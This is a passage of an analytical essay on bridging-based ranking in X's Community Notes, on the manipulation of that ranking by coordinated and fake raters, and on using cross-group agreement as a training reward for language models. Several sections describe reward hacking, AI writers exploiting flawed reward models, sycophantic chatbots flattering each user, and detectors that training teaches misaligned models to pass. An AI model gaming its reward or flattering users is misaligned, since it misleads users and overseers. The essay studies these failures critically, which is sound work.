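Notes about the most divisive subjects are the least likely to be published. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2 per cent of notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4 per cent of those about elections, 6.7 per cent about immigration and 6.3 per cent about Israel and Gaza. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, checked false claims about the American midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of them.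 Flagging only some false claims may also make the others more believable. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an earlier experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings look more accurate.

The method always involves some delay because X has to wait for ratings from both sides before it shows a note. X also holds some promising notes back while it gathers more ratings. Even an accurate correction does little good if it appears after most readers have moved on.

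Raters are especially scarce in small languages. The typical note in Greek script had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8 per cent of Greek notes, compared with 10.9 per cent overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent. The rule itself therefore doesn't seem to disadvantage Greek notes, and recruiting more Greek-speaking raters should help more than lowering the threshold for publication.

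Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes going further and publishing a note once the evidence for it matches what X has accepted before, regardless of how many people have rated it. Relying on fewer ratings speeds up publication, but it also gives a handful of dishonest ratings more influence over the decision.

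### Vetoes and false opponents

The easiest way to abuse bridging is to block content. In the worked example, the small camp is a fifth of the raters. If all of them rate a note unhelpful, its note term can't rise above 0, however the large camp rates it.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated a group that misrated helpful notes only if the notes had a particular slant. When the group made up about 20 per cent of raters, none of the targeted notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. X could notice if notes of one slant disappeared, but it might struggle to tell a campaign from honest disagreement, since contributors already tend to flag and rate content they disagree with.

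Getting a bad note published is harder, because it takes approval from both sides. Coordinated raters can try to fake this by posing as members of the other side. Suppose all 800 raters in the large camp approve of note A and none of the 200 in the small camp do. Adding 134 fake accounts to the large camp would change nothing, since its approval is already 100 per cent. If those accounts pass for members of the small camp, that camp's approval appears to rise from 0 to 40 per cent, and note A narrowly overtakes note B. Fake supporters have the most effect in the small camp because the formula gives it extra weight.

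X's software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a coordinated group can appear more diverse than it is. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, simulated this kind of manipulation on X's historical data. They found that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. No note that scored low enough to count as unhelpful could get through this way. The researchers tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and didn't manipulate any notes on the live system.

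They also found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The software in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, from one end of the viewpoint scale to the other, and scores the note by the line's height in the middle. A low rating at one end can tilt the line so that the middle rises. Max-min agreement doesn't have this flaw, because another disapproval can never raise a group's approval rate. *Needs More Ratings* makes the broader criticism that nobody has formally stated what bridging guarantees, so researchers have to discover its weaknesses by experiment.

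X looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. Because of this research, it also compares a note's overall score with its score from ratings X asked for, and doesn't show the note if the two differ too much. A simple model estimates that if X asks one contributor in a hundred, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts. This estimate doesn't come from attacks on the full system.

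The threat isn't only theoretical. Indicator has reported on a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

### More than one kind of disagreement

A note can also fail because people disagree along lines the model doesn't represent. For example, if a note about vaccines cites a public health agency, people who trust the agency may find the note helpful and people who distrust it may not, whether they are on the left or the right. X's model has only one viewpoint scale, so if that scale tracks politics, it doesn't capture this separate split over trust in institutions.

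Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one scale is enough by refitting the core model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. They also compared models with different numbers of scales on how well they predicted ratings held back from training, using a smaller, more recent set of ratings:

| Viewpoint scales | Typical prediction error (on a 0–1 rating) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
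| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

A second scale clearly helped, and a third barely did. To check that the second scale captured something about the raters and not just the topics, the researchers estimated people's positions from notes on eight topics, then used those positions to predict how the same people had rated notes on two others, Covid and Ukraine. Adding the second scale cut the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for Covid and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine.

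They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about Covid and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. That is plausible, but they did not measure trust directly, and region or language may explain part of the pattern.

Notes that divide raters on the second scale are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of those with the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7 per cent of those with the most.

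Adding a second scale to X's model wouldn't get these notes published under the current rule, because they also get low note terms in the model with two scales. Some may simply be less helpful, so X isn't necessarily wrong to block them. But the simpler model loses the information that people at one end of the second scale do find them helpful.

Platforms would then have to choose between requiring agreement across both divides, which would block even more notes, and accepting agreement across either, which would let more through. Selvam and colleagues also warn that with added scales, the model might learn to bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes. A note could then earn credit for pleasing both fans and critics of sarcasm, even if only one political side believed it.

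### Minority views and unpopular truths

If note A is a true correction that the small camp refuses to accept, both bridging methods still rank it below note B, just as they would if it were partisan spin. Critics of bridging worry about this most, and Community Notes gives them some grounds. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 study of 13 countries in which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Community Notes does too little about polarising content around elections. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), who argue that moderation by consensus pressures raters in the minority to side with the majority, and who would instead give more weight to raters who have proved reliable.

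Bridging may favour moderates when it ranks comments and opinions. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts that both groups like are about a player who once played for both teams, bridging will fill the page with those posts and push down what most fans came to discuss.

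In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) write that bridging should help people understand and respect one another across divides while they continue to disagree, and that it is not about "making everyone believe the same things". That aim is reasonable, but a formula that counts approvals can't distinguish a respectful argument from a post that avoids the argument altogether. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest that a ranking that covers many topics may need to account for the topic. A post about abortion could then compete with other posts about abortion rather than with pictures of puppies.

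Revel and colleagues offer a more precise remedy, borrowing a rule called justified representation from the theory of elections. Suppose a site with n users picks k comments to highlight. Whenever a group of at least n/k users all approve of the same comment, the rule requires that at least one of them approve of a highlighted comment. The site then picks the set with the highest bridging score, or the highest score for civility or engagement, among those that meet this condition.

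With 100 users and five comments, the rule protects any such group of 20 or more, so the small camp in the worked example would qualify if its members agreed on a comment. With four comments, the threshold rises to 25 and the small camp no longer qualifies. The site doesn't need to know anyone's politics or sort people into camps, because people's approvals determine the groups.

Revel and colleagues tried the rule on comments about campus protests. It gave more people a highlighted comment they approved of, without compromising other measures of the conversation's quality. They also found mathematically that the rule usually reduces quality only slightly when opinions fall into a few clusters. But the requirement is weak, because a group of 20 counts as represented if just one of its members likes one of the highlighted comments.

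A stricter version also requires each highlighted comment to stand for roughly the same number of people. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several ways of choosing opinions, including bridging, and found that none was best by every democratic standard. The paper's own method, which adds variety to the stricter rule, offered the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity when choosing about one to five opinions.

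Representation helps when a platform is choosing several comments, because an unpopular view can take one of the places. It doesn't help X decide whether to show a single correction that one side rejects. Where there are too few raters to show agreement, Andreou and Sirivianos recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging. This would also work for true claims that one camp will never accept, but someone other than the raters would have to judge what is true, and Community Notes was meant to take that job away from central editors.

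## Can agreement across groups serve as a reward for a generative model?

X built its bridging formula to choose among notes that volunteers had already written. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems submit notes, which raters judge like any others. A developer could go further and train a model to write whatever people on both sides are likely to approve of.

### Turning community ratings into a reward

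Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed this kind of training and named it reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. It would work like this:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of rater would respond to a note.
2. A language model drafts notes on a misleading post, and the reward model predicts each type's rating of each draft.
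3. Software runs the bridging formula on the predicted ratings to get a note term for each draft.
4. Training makes drafts with high note terms more likely.

Human raters would still decide which notes X publishes.

Take the two camps from the earlier example, where the large camp has 80 per cent of the raters and the note term is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.5. Suppose the reward model makes these predictions for two drafts:

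| Draft | Large camp | Small camp | All raters | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the claim and mocks the politician who made it | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.05 |
| Corrects the claim and links to the official figures | 80% | 60% | 76% | 0.20 |

A reward based on the average rater would favour the mocking draft, while RLCF would favour the second because it gives the small camp as much weight as the large one.

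Li and colleagues didn't train a model this way. X has since trained one on Community Notes data, but it hasn't said whether the bridging score was the reward. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own system, Community Writer. It drafts notes with ordinary Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training that used "inputs about what people previously found helpful". In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who leads product work on Community Notes, said a related feature allows "continuous learning from community feedback".

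X uses predicted agreement to select notes. Community Writer takes up to three drafts from each model, and a small classifier trained on past ratings and outcomes picks each model's best draft. Another model, trained to predict whether a note will win approval from both sides, then helps to reject weak drafts. This is best-of-N selection with a small N and some extra filters. Miller and colleagues don't compare CN Grok's notes with ordinary Grok's, so it is unclear what CN Grok's training added.

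The name RLCF can mislead because it doesn't always refer to rewarding agreement across groups. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training a model to propose research ideas, with a reward model trained to predict which of two papers gets more citations. Citations measure popularity among researchers, and a paper can collect thousands from a single school of thought.

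### Half the notes on X

AI writers came to write a large share of Community Notes within a year. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, found that they wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026, one AI writer, Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed, while receiving 22 per cent of the ratings. Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes X showed each day had grown by 86 per cent since AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a published note, 42 per cent had no human-written proposal.

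Two studies compared AI notes with human ones and got opposite results for the share that X published:

| | AI notes, R Street | Human notes, R Street | AI notes, Li and Bakker | Human notes, Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

R Street compared AI notes with human notes across the whole platform. This comparison favours AI notes, because AI writers mostly work on posts that users have flagged, where a note is more likely to attract raters. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. This comparison favours human notes. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66 per cent of the time. Human notes also collected a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI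 notes, and the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

To get round this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. The shares of notes that would have been published, 2.4 and 1.9 per cent, were too close to tell apart.

They also broke down individual ratings by viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model gives these averages:

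| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 |

AI notes do better across the political spectrum, as Li and Bakker conclude, but almost all of the gain comes from raters on the left and in the centre. A max-min score, which counts only the least satisfied group, would barely change, because right-leaning raters were already that group. The notes' sources may partly explain the small gain on the right. R Street found that AI notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites, which some people on the right distrust.

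These studies measure raters' opinions of the notes, not the notes' accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of the Community Notes it examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate. That supports using bridging to filter human-written notes, but it doesn't show that approval and accuracy will stay so closely linked once a model is trained to win approval.

AI writers make mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Another AI note claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and raters blocked it too. More often, AI writers misjudge which posts need a note. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, about half said that the post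 hadn't needed one, as when an AI writer fact-checked a joke about a meme.

Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. A blind spot in one of X's reward models could therefore affect a large share of the fact-checks that X's users see.

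### Statements written for a group

DeepMind tried something close to RLCF years before Li and colleagues named it. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. Each person wrote an opinion, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. People then rated the drafts for quality and how much they agreed with them.

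The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on drafts with high quality ratings, whatever their level of agreement, so that it would keep proposing a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which predicted how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given statement. The fine-tuned model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model predicted every member's agreement with each, and software kept the draft with the best group score:

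group score = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where u is one person's predicted agreement and α is how much the score penalises inequality. At α = 0 this is the plain average. As α grows, the least satisfied person counts for more, until only that person matters, as in max-min agreement. Suppose four people's predicted agreement with two drafts, on a scale from 1 to 7, looks like this:

| Draft | Predicted agreement | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Least satisfied person only |
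|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases three people | 7, 7, 7, 2 | 5.75 | 5.12 | 4.31 | 2 |
| Is acceptable to all four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean. The first draft scores higher when α is 0 or 1, and the second when α is 2 or more.

More than 70 per cent of the time, participants preferred the selected statements to those of models that had only been prompted. More than 65 per cent of the time, they also preferred them to the best opinion written by a person, but those people had been stating their own views, not looking for a compromise. The choice of α didn't reliably change average agreement or the agreement of the least satisfied person, possibly because 16 drafts from the same model, based on the same opinions, were too similar.

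In another test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the prompt. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements reflected what people had written and weren't just agreeable prose that would suit any group.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this approach further in the Habermas Machine, published in *Science* in October 2024, and tested it against a better human comparison. Again a language model wrote candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided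 after the process.

Both projects used predicted agreement mainly to choose among drafts. Konya and colleagues also told their model to keep the participants' own words and phrases when it condensed the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' statements, which left it little room to win people over with its own rhetoric. Human experts reviewed the drafts before the final vote.

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used agreement across groups indirectly to train a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the principles with high agreement across opinion groups into a written constitution, then trained a model using an AI judge that compared answers against it. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and did about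 as well on language and maths tests.

The two sides had agreed on the principles, but neither rated the answers. People who all want a chatbot to be fair may disagree about whether a particular answer is fair, and here the AI judge decides. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with attractive-sounding values showed how much can depend on the judge's instructions.

### Training for the least satisfied group

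MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, does train a model on a form of cross-group agreement. It fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains the chat model to increase

the lowest, across all groups, of (that group's average reward − β × distance from the starting model).

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the earlier method's tests, in which a model writes film reviews. The majority of simulated raters preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The earlier method was supposed to protect the minority, but it served them badly when they made up less than about 20 per cent of raters.

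The problem is a lack of data from smaller groups. The margin of error for a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies, so a group that supplies 5 per cent of the comparisons has a margin about 4.4 times as wide as a group that supplies the other 95 per cent. Training then optimizes heavily for the smaller group's preferences, which the reward model estimates poorly.

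Mukherjee and colleagues use everyone's comparisons to learn which features of an answer people care about, and use each group's own comparisons only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. In tests on film reviews, maths and dialogue, this raised the win rate by up to 20 per cent compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

These results show that training for the worst-off group is feasible, but the film-review test is much easier than politics because a review can be both positive and concise. A note can't fully satisfy both groups if one wants it to call a claim false and the other wants it to call the claim true.

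### Appeals that work on both sides

Bridging removes much of the reward for partisan appeals. In the two-camp example, a jab that gains 10 points of approval in the large camp and loses 10 in the small one leaves the note term unchanged. But a confident tone that gains 10 points in both camps raises it from 0.20 to 0.30, whether or not the confidence is justified. Training a model on this reward therefore shifts the incentive away from exploiting one camp's prejudices and toward exploiting weaknesses that both camps share.

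Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking". A model could learn to write polished notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. As models improve, they could also assemble evidence for nearly any claim, and volunteers who spend a minute or two on a rating would struggle to spot the flaw.

AI notes on X already have some features that a model could exploit. R Street found that they had a median length of 363 characters, against 245 for human notes, and an average of 2.2 links, against 1.4. Raters who liked AI notes often praised their sources. Good sources do improve a note, and nothing in the study suggests that the links were bogus. But a rater who counts links without opening them would reward links that don't support the note as much as links that do, and a reward model trained on that rater's judgements would do the same.

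More raters, or more diverse ones, wouldn't help with a bias that everyone shares. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters better tools, such as a debate between two AI systems in which one attacks a note's sources and logic and the other defends them. Raters would then judge the debate instead of evaluating the note on their own. This might expose a false citation, but the debaters could also learn to persuade. A developer could instead have professional fact-checkers examine a random sample of the highest-scoring notes, where mistakes that appeal to everyone would be most common.

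### When the predicted raters are wrong

RLCF trains on predicted ratings because people can't rate every draft. The language model can therefore raise its reward by writing notes that the reward model predicts a group will like, even if the group won't.

Suppose the reward model has noticed that the small camp tends to approve of notes that cite a certain newspaper. The language model adds a link to that newspaper to the draft that mocks the politician:

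| | Large camp | Small camp | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 95% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Actual approval | 95% | 15% | 0.05 |

This draft beats the honest one, which scored 0.20. Half of the score comes from the small camp, whose tastes the reward model has the least data on. Mukherjee and colleagues' method should reduce this kind of error. But if the shared features come mostly from the majority's comparisons, they may leave out something that only the small camp cares about.

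Real raters can correct the mistake. On X, the small camp would see the draft and reject it, and those ratings would become new training data. Community Writer also checks incoming ratings every minute and, once at least three people have rated a note, deletes it if it is unlikely to succeed. Public notes are a relatively safe place to try RLCF, because a note that exploits the reward model still has to win over people before X shows it widely. Even a draft can do some harm, as the false note about the protest video shows. A chatbot's answers normally reach the user without any such vote.

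### Blandness and false balance

A reward for agreement may also favour text that says very little. Li and colleagues expect a model trained only on the predicted score to settle on a single inoffensive style. They suggest an extra reward for notes that are new in style or approach, partly to keep the model searching for better ways to explain things. That might keep notes from sounding alike, but the model could just as easily write novel notes that avoid the point.

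An example from Bakker and colleagues shows how a model's statement can lose the substance of people's opinions. They chose it at random from groups of three who had disagreed. The question was whether to lower speed limits. One person said yes, mainly because of pollution, another wanted some limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement called current limits appropriate, although two of the three had wanted at least some of them lowered. It also asked for stricter enforcement near schools and proposed educating drivers about pollution, though nobody had mentioned education.

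The Habermas Machine's round of criticism addresses this problem well. Before the group adopts a statement, people can object if it has dropped their main demand, and Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements incorporated dissenters' views. A reward computed from predicted agreement doesn't include this step unless the developer adds it.

False balance is more serious, because on some questions one side is wrong. In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the other, and Pratt had gained 21,870 votes across the two updates. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes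 debunked it, including 13 written by AI, and X showed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings but no consensus among raters.

A model trained on the bridging score would receive little reward for these corrections, however accurate they were, and might learn to soften them. In the same episode, an early AI-drafted note described a batch of results in which other candidates gained votes and Pratt gained none. The note matched the screenshot but was misleading about the count. DiResta blames the tool for checking the image but not the claim behind it, so the reward didn't cause the error, and raters didn't approve the note. But a reward for agreement gives a model an incentive to produce wording that is similarly accurate but misleading.

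Avoiding the subject is an easier way to keep the score up, and X's rules already encourage it. The more reliably an AI writer gets notes published, the more it may submit. X calculates a hit rate,

(published notes − rejected notes) ÷ all notes,

leaving out notes with no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 20 per cent may submit 500 notes a day, and one with 10 per cent may submit 50. Take a writer with 20 published notes out of 100 and no rejections. If it adds 100 accurate corrections of election rumours, and all of them attract many ratings but no consensus, its hit rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent and it loses nine tenths of its quota.

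Community Writer also uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a published note, and skips many of the others. Miller and colleagues sensibly explain that volunteers have limited time and many posts get too few views to attract ten ratings. But a model trained on whether notes get published could also learn to skip subjects on which the two sides rarely agree, such as elections.

Some evidence suggests that AI note writers aren't timid. In R Street's data, X published 15.8 per cent of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7 per cent of human ones. A note can be neutral in tone without compromising on the facts, and raters often accept a blunt correction if it is well sourced. Human writers can also cover what AI writers avoid, and 30 per cent of posts with a published note had no AI proposal. Agreement across groups seems to work well as a reward for finding the most acceptable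 way to state a fact, but it shouldn't determine which facts a model states.

### Private answers

Agreement is most useful as a reward when many people have to share one text. A group statement is the clearest case, because its quality depends largely on whether the members agree with it. Public notes are a reasonable second case, provided someone checks their accuracy separately. Agreement might also suit summaries of a public debate or a chatbot's standard explanation of a contested law.

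Most chatbot answers have only one reader. Suppose left-wing and right-wing users ask a chatbot about gun control, and it tells each side what they want to hear. If 90 per cent of users on each side approve of their own answers, the chatbot's lowest approval rate in either group is 90 per cent. A single careful answer that 70 per cent of each side would accept scores lower. The flattering chatbot gets high approval from both groups without bridging them, because neither side saw the other's answer.

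A developer can close this loophole by scoring every answer on predicted ratings from both sides. If only 10 per cent of right-wing raters would accept the answer written for the left-wing user, its max-min score falls to 10 per cent, and the careful answer scores higher. This might have helped in Williams and colleagues' simulated political conversations, where the model learned to agree with each user's politics. The method would need testing, since the reward model could be wrong about how either side would react.

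For personal advice, it is hard to say which groups should agree. Left-wing and right-wing raters would probably both object to a chatbot that encouraged a gambler to steal from work. But a panel drawn entirely from one party would do almost as well, because the protection comes from asking people other than the user. Bridging helps only if the groups differ on the question at hand. It could also do harm, since a gay teenager asking how to come out shouldn't have to settle for advice that people who disapprove of homosexuality would rate highly.

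A private answer is often meant to be tailored to the person who asked. A nervous beginner and an experienced investor may need different explanations of the same fund, and each might find the other's useless. A reward that required both to approve would push the chatbot towards an explanation that suits neither.

When partners quarrel, the two sides are individuals rather than political parties. A developer could reward advice that both partners would consider fair, which would discourage the one-sided approval that Cheng and colleagues' participants liked. But the chatbot has usually heard from only one partner, so the reward model would have to guess the other's reaction from the user's account.

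## Are these signals safer as tests of a finished model than as training rewards?

A developer who doesn't trust a signal enough to train on it can still use it to check the finished model. For example, a company could train on expert annotators' judgements, then ask users whether they regret following the model's advice, and release the model only if few do. The model can't learn to exploit the regret question during training because users' answers don't affect the reward.

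This protection has limits. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on users before launch, and their approval helped persuade the company to release it.

### From company goal to training reward

Each of the four levels at which Cunningham and colleagues say platforms pursue a metric has a rough equivalent for chatbots:

| Level | On a platform | For a chatbot | When the signal has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
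| Company goal | Daily users or revenue | Weekly users or subscriptions | When managers set priorities |
| Long-term holdout | Users who miss 6 to 12 months of changes | Users who stay on an old model | Once or twice a year |
| Launch test | Clicks over a week or two | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage for a candidate model | At each release |
| Ranking weight | Predicted reaction to each post | Training reward, or the score in best-of-N selection | At every update or answer |

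A metric used in one row of this table can later be used in a lower row. A team told to increase weekly users will favour candidate models that bring people back, and may then look for a training reward that predicts return visits.

Han and colleagues used Meta's model of heart reactions in training and also recommended using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. They based that recommendation on the model's accurate predictions for ten earlier chatbots. Meta hadn't directly trained those chatbots to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show how well the check would work on a chatbot that had learned to exploit the model.

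### How much pressure does a launch test exert?

Choosing one of ten candidate models conveys at most

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Meta's training ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, and picked the best of four answers each time. A choice from four conveys up to 2 bits, which makes a total of up to

10,000 × 128 × 2 ≈ 2.6 million bits.

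Three reward models shared that total, and many of the choices would have given the same information. Even so, training can pass on far more detail about what a signal rewards than testing a finished model can.

Choosing the best of ten can also make any trait at most ten times as common. If one candidate in a thousand has a trick that fools the survey, the chance of releasing it rises to 1 per cent at most. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a related limit on how far selecting the best of n can move the results from the starting distribution:

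log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 2.0 bits when n is 10.

But as Wahi points out, a small move can do a lot of damage if the fault is already common. If half of all candidates flatter users, a set of ten will include at least one that does 99.9 per cent of the time, and users may well prefer it. A launch test therefore protects well against rare faults but much less against those that many candidates learned in training.

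### Which models pass?

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of a test that works well after training but fails when used as part of training. Suppose only 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, roughly one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards models until one passes therefore has an even chance of ending up with an aligned one.

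Now suppose the developer trains every model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass. Nearly all the models will pass, and the chance of getting an aligned one will probably stay at about 10 per cent.

The even chance depends on the developer picking models at random and keeping the first that passes. In practice, developers study the scores and use them to decide what to try next, which is a step towards training on the test. Discarding models is also expensive, because only 180 of the 1,000 pass and the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

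A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that holding a signal back isn't always best. It uses Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (share of good models that pass ÷ share of bad models that pass).

In the first example, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test. Good models pass nine times as often as bad ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being good. Suppose that training on the signal makes half of all models good but weakens the test, so that good models pass only twice as often as bad ones. The odds that a passing model is good are then 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Training on a signal makes a passing model more likely to be good if it raises the odds before the test by a larger factor than it weakens the test.

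By the same formula, a test makes things worse if flatterers are more likely to pass it than honest chatbots. Suppose 90 per cent of candidate chatbots are honest and the rest are flatterers. In a trial with users, 40 per cent of the honest ones beat the current chatbot, compared with 80 per cent of the flatterers. The odds of honesty fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so only 82 per cent of the winners are honest. The developer would be more likely to get an honest chatbot by picking a candidate at random. If a signal favours flattery, moving it from training to the launch test reduces the pressure towards flattery but doesn't remove it.

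### Launches add up

Several launches can apply much more selection pressure than one, because the choices multiply if each set of candidates builds on the last model chosen. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It hasn't said how many candidates it considered, but if it had chosen each update from ten, the combined selection would be equivalent to choosing one model from up to 100,000, or up to 16.6 bits.

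That is still tiny compared with training, but besides learning which candidate won, engineers see the scores, work out what users liked and build more of it into the next version. Wahi gives an example in which a revision to a system's written instructions alone raised an AI judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revision did this by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its job.

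Choosing the top scorer from many models also favors lucky ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, before releasing Llama 4. To see how much a company could gain from publishing only its best score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena voters also tend to prefer answers that validate the user, so a company that picks the top scorer from 27 models may be selecting for flattery as well as luck.

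A long-term holdout can detect changes that are too small for any one launch test to detect. Suppose each of ten launches makes users 0.02 standard deviations more dependent on a chatbot. By the same formula as for wellbeing surveys, a company would need about 39,200 people in each group to detect one launch's effect. If the effects add up to 0.2, it would need about 392 people in each group to detect the total.

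A holdout is harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a feed, because the old model will also know less and make more mistakes. It would be cleaner to train two current models that differ only in one reward, as Meta did with hearts, and follow their users for months.

### Sums, floors and vetoes

Developers who do train on users' reactions usually combine them with other signals. Take someone who asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's café. One reward model predicts how much the user will approve of each answer, and another predicts how honest people outside the conversation would find it:

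| Answer | User approval | Outside honesty rating | Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.4) | With an honesty floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the café a sure thing | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.69** | Not allowed |
| Explains the risks kindly | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | **Wins on approval** |
| Dismisses the idea bluntly | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Allowed, but loses on approval |

The manipulative answer gets the higher weighted sum because its extra approval outweighs its dishonesty. Equal weights would fix this case, since the kind answer would score 0.675 and the manipulative one 0.625. But if the kind answer's approval were only 0.50, it would score 0.60 and lose again. Under a constraint, the developer maximises approval only among answers that reach the floor for honesty, so no amount of approval can make up for too little honesty.

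A veto sets the reward to zero when an answer fails a check. *CARE* (2026) keeps the ordinary reward if an answer passes every check against reward hacking and sets it to zero if the answer fails any. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives zero if an answer fails one essential requirement or only partly meets two. In the café example, a check for hiding serious risks would veto the first answer.

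Constraints in training often apply to a model's average performance, so they can miss poor treatment of a few users. A chatbot that scored 0.70 for honesty with 98 per cent of users and 0 with the rest would average 0.69 and still meet the floor. The models trained by Williams and colleagues behaved this way when 2 per cent of users were exploitable. The floor would catch this only if it applied to each answer or to the users who are treated worst.

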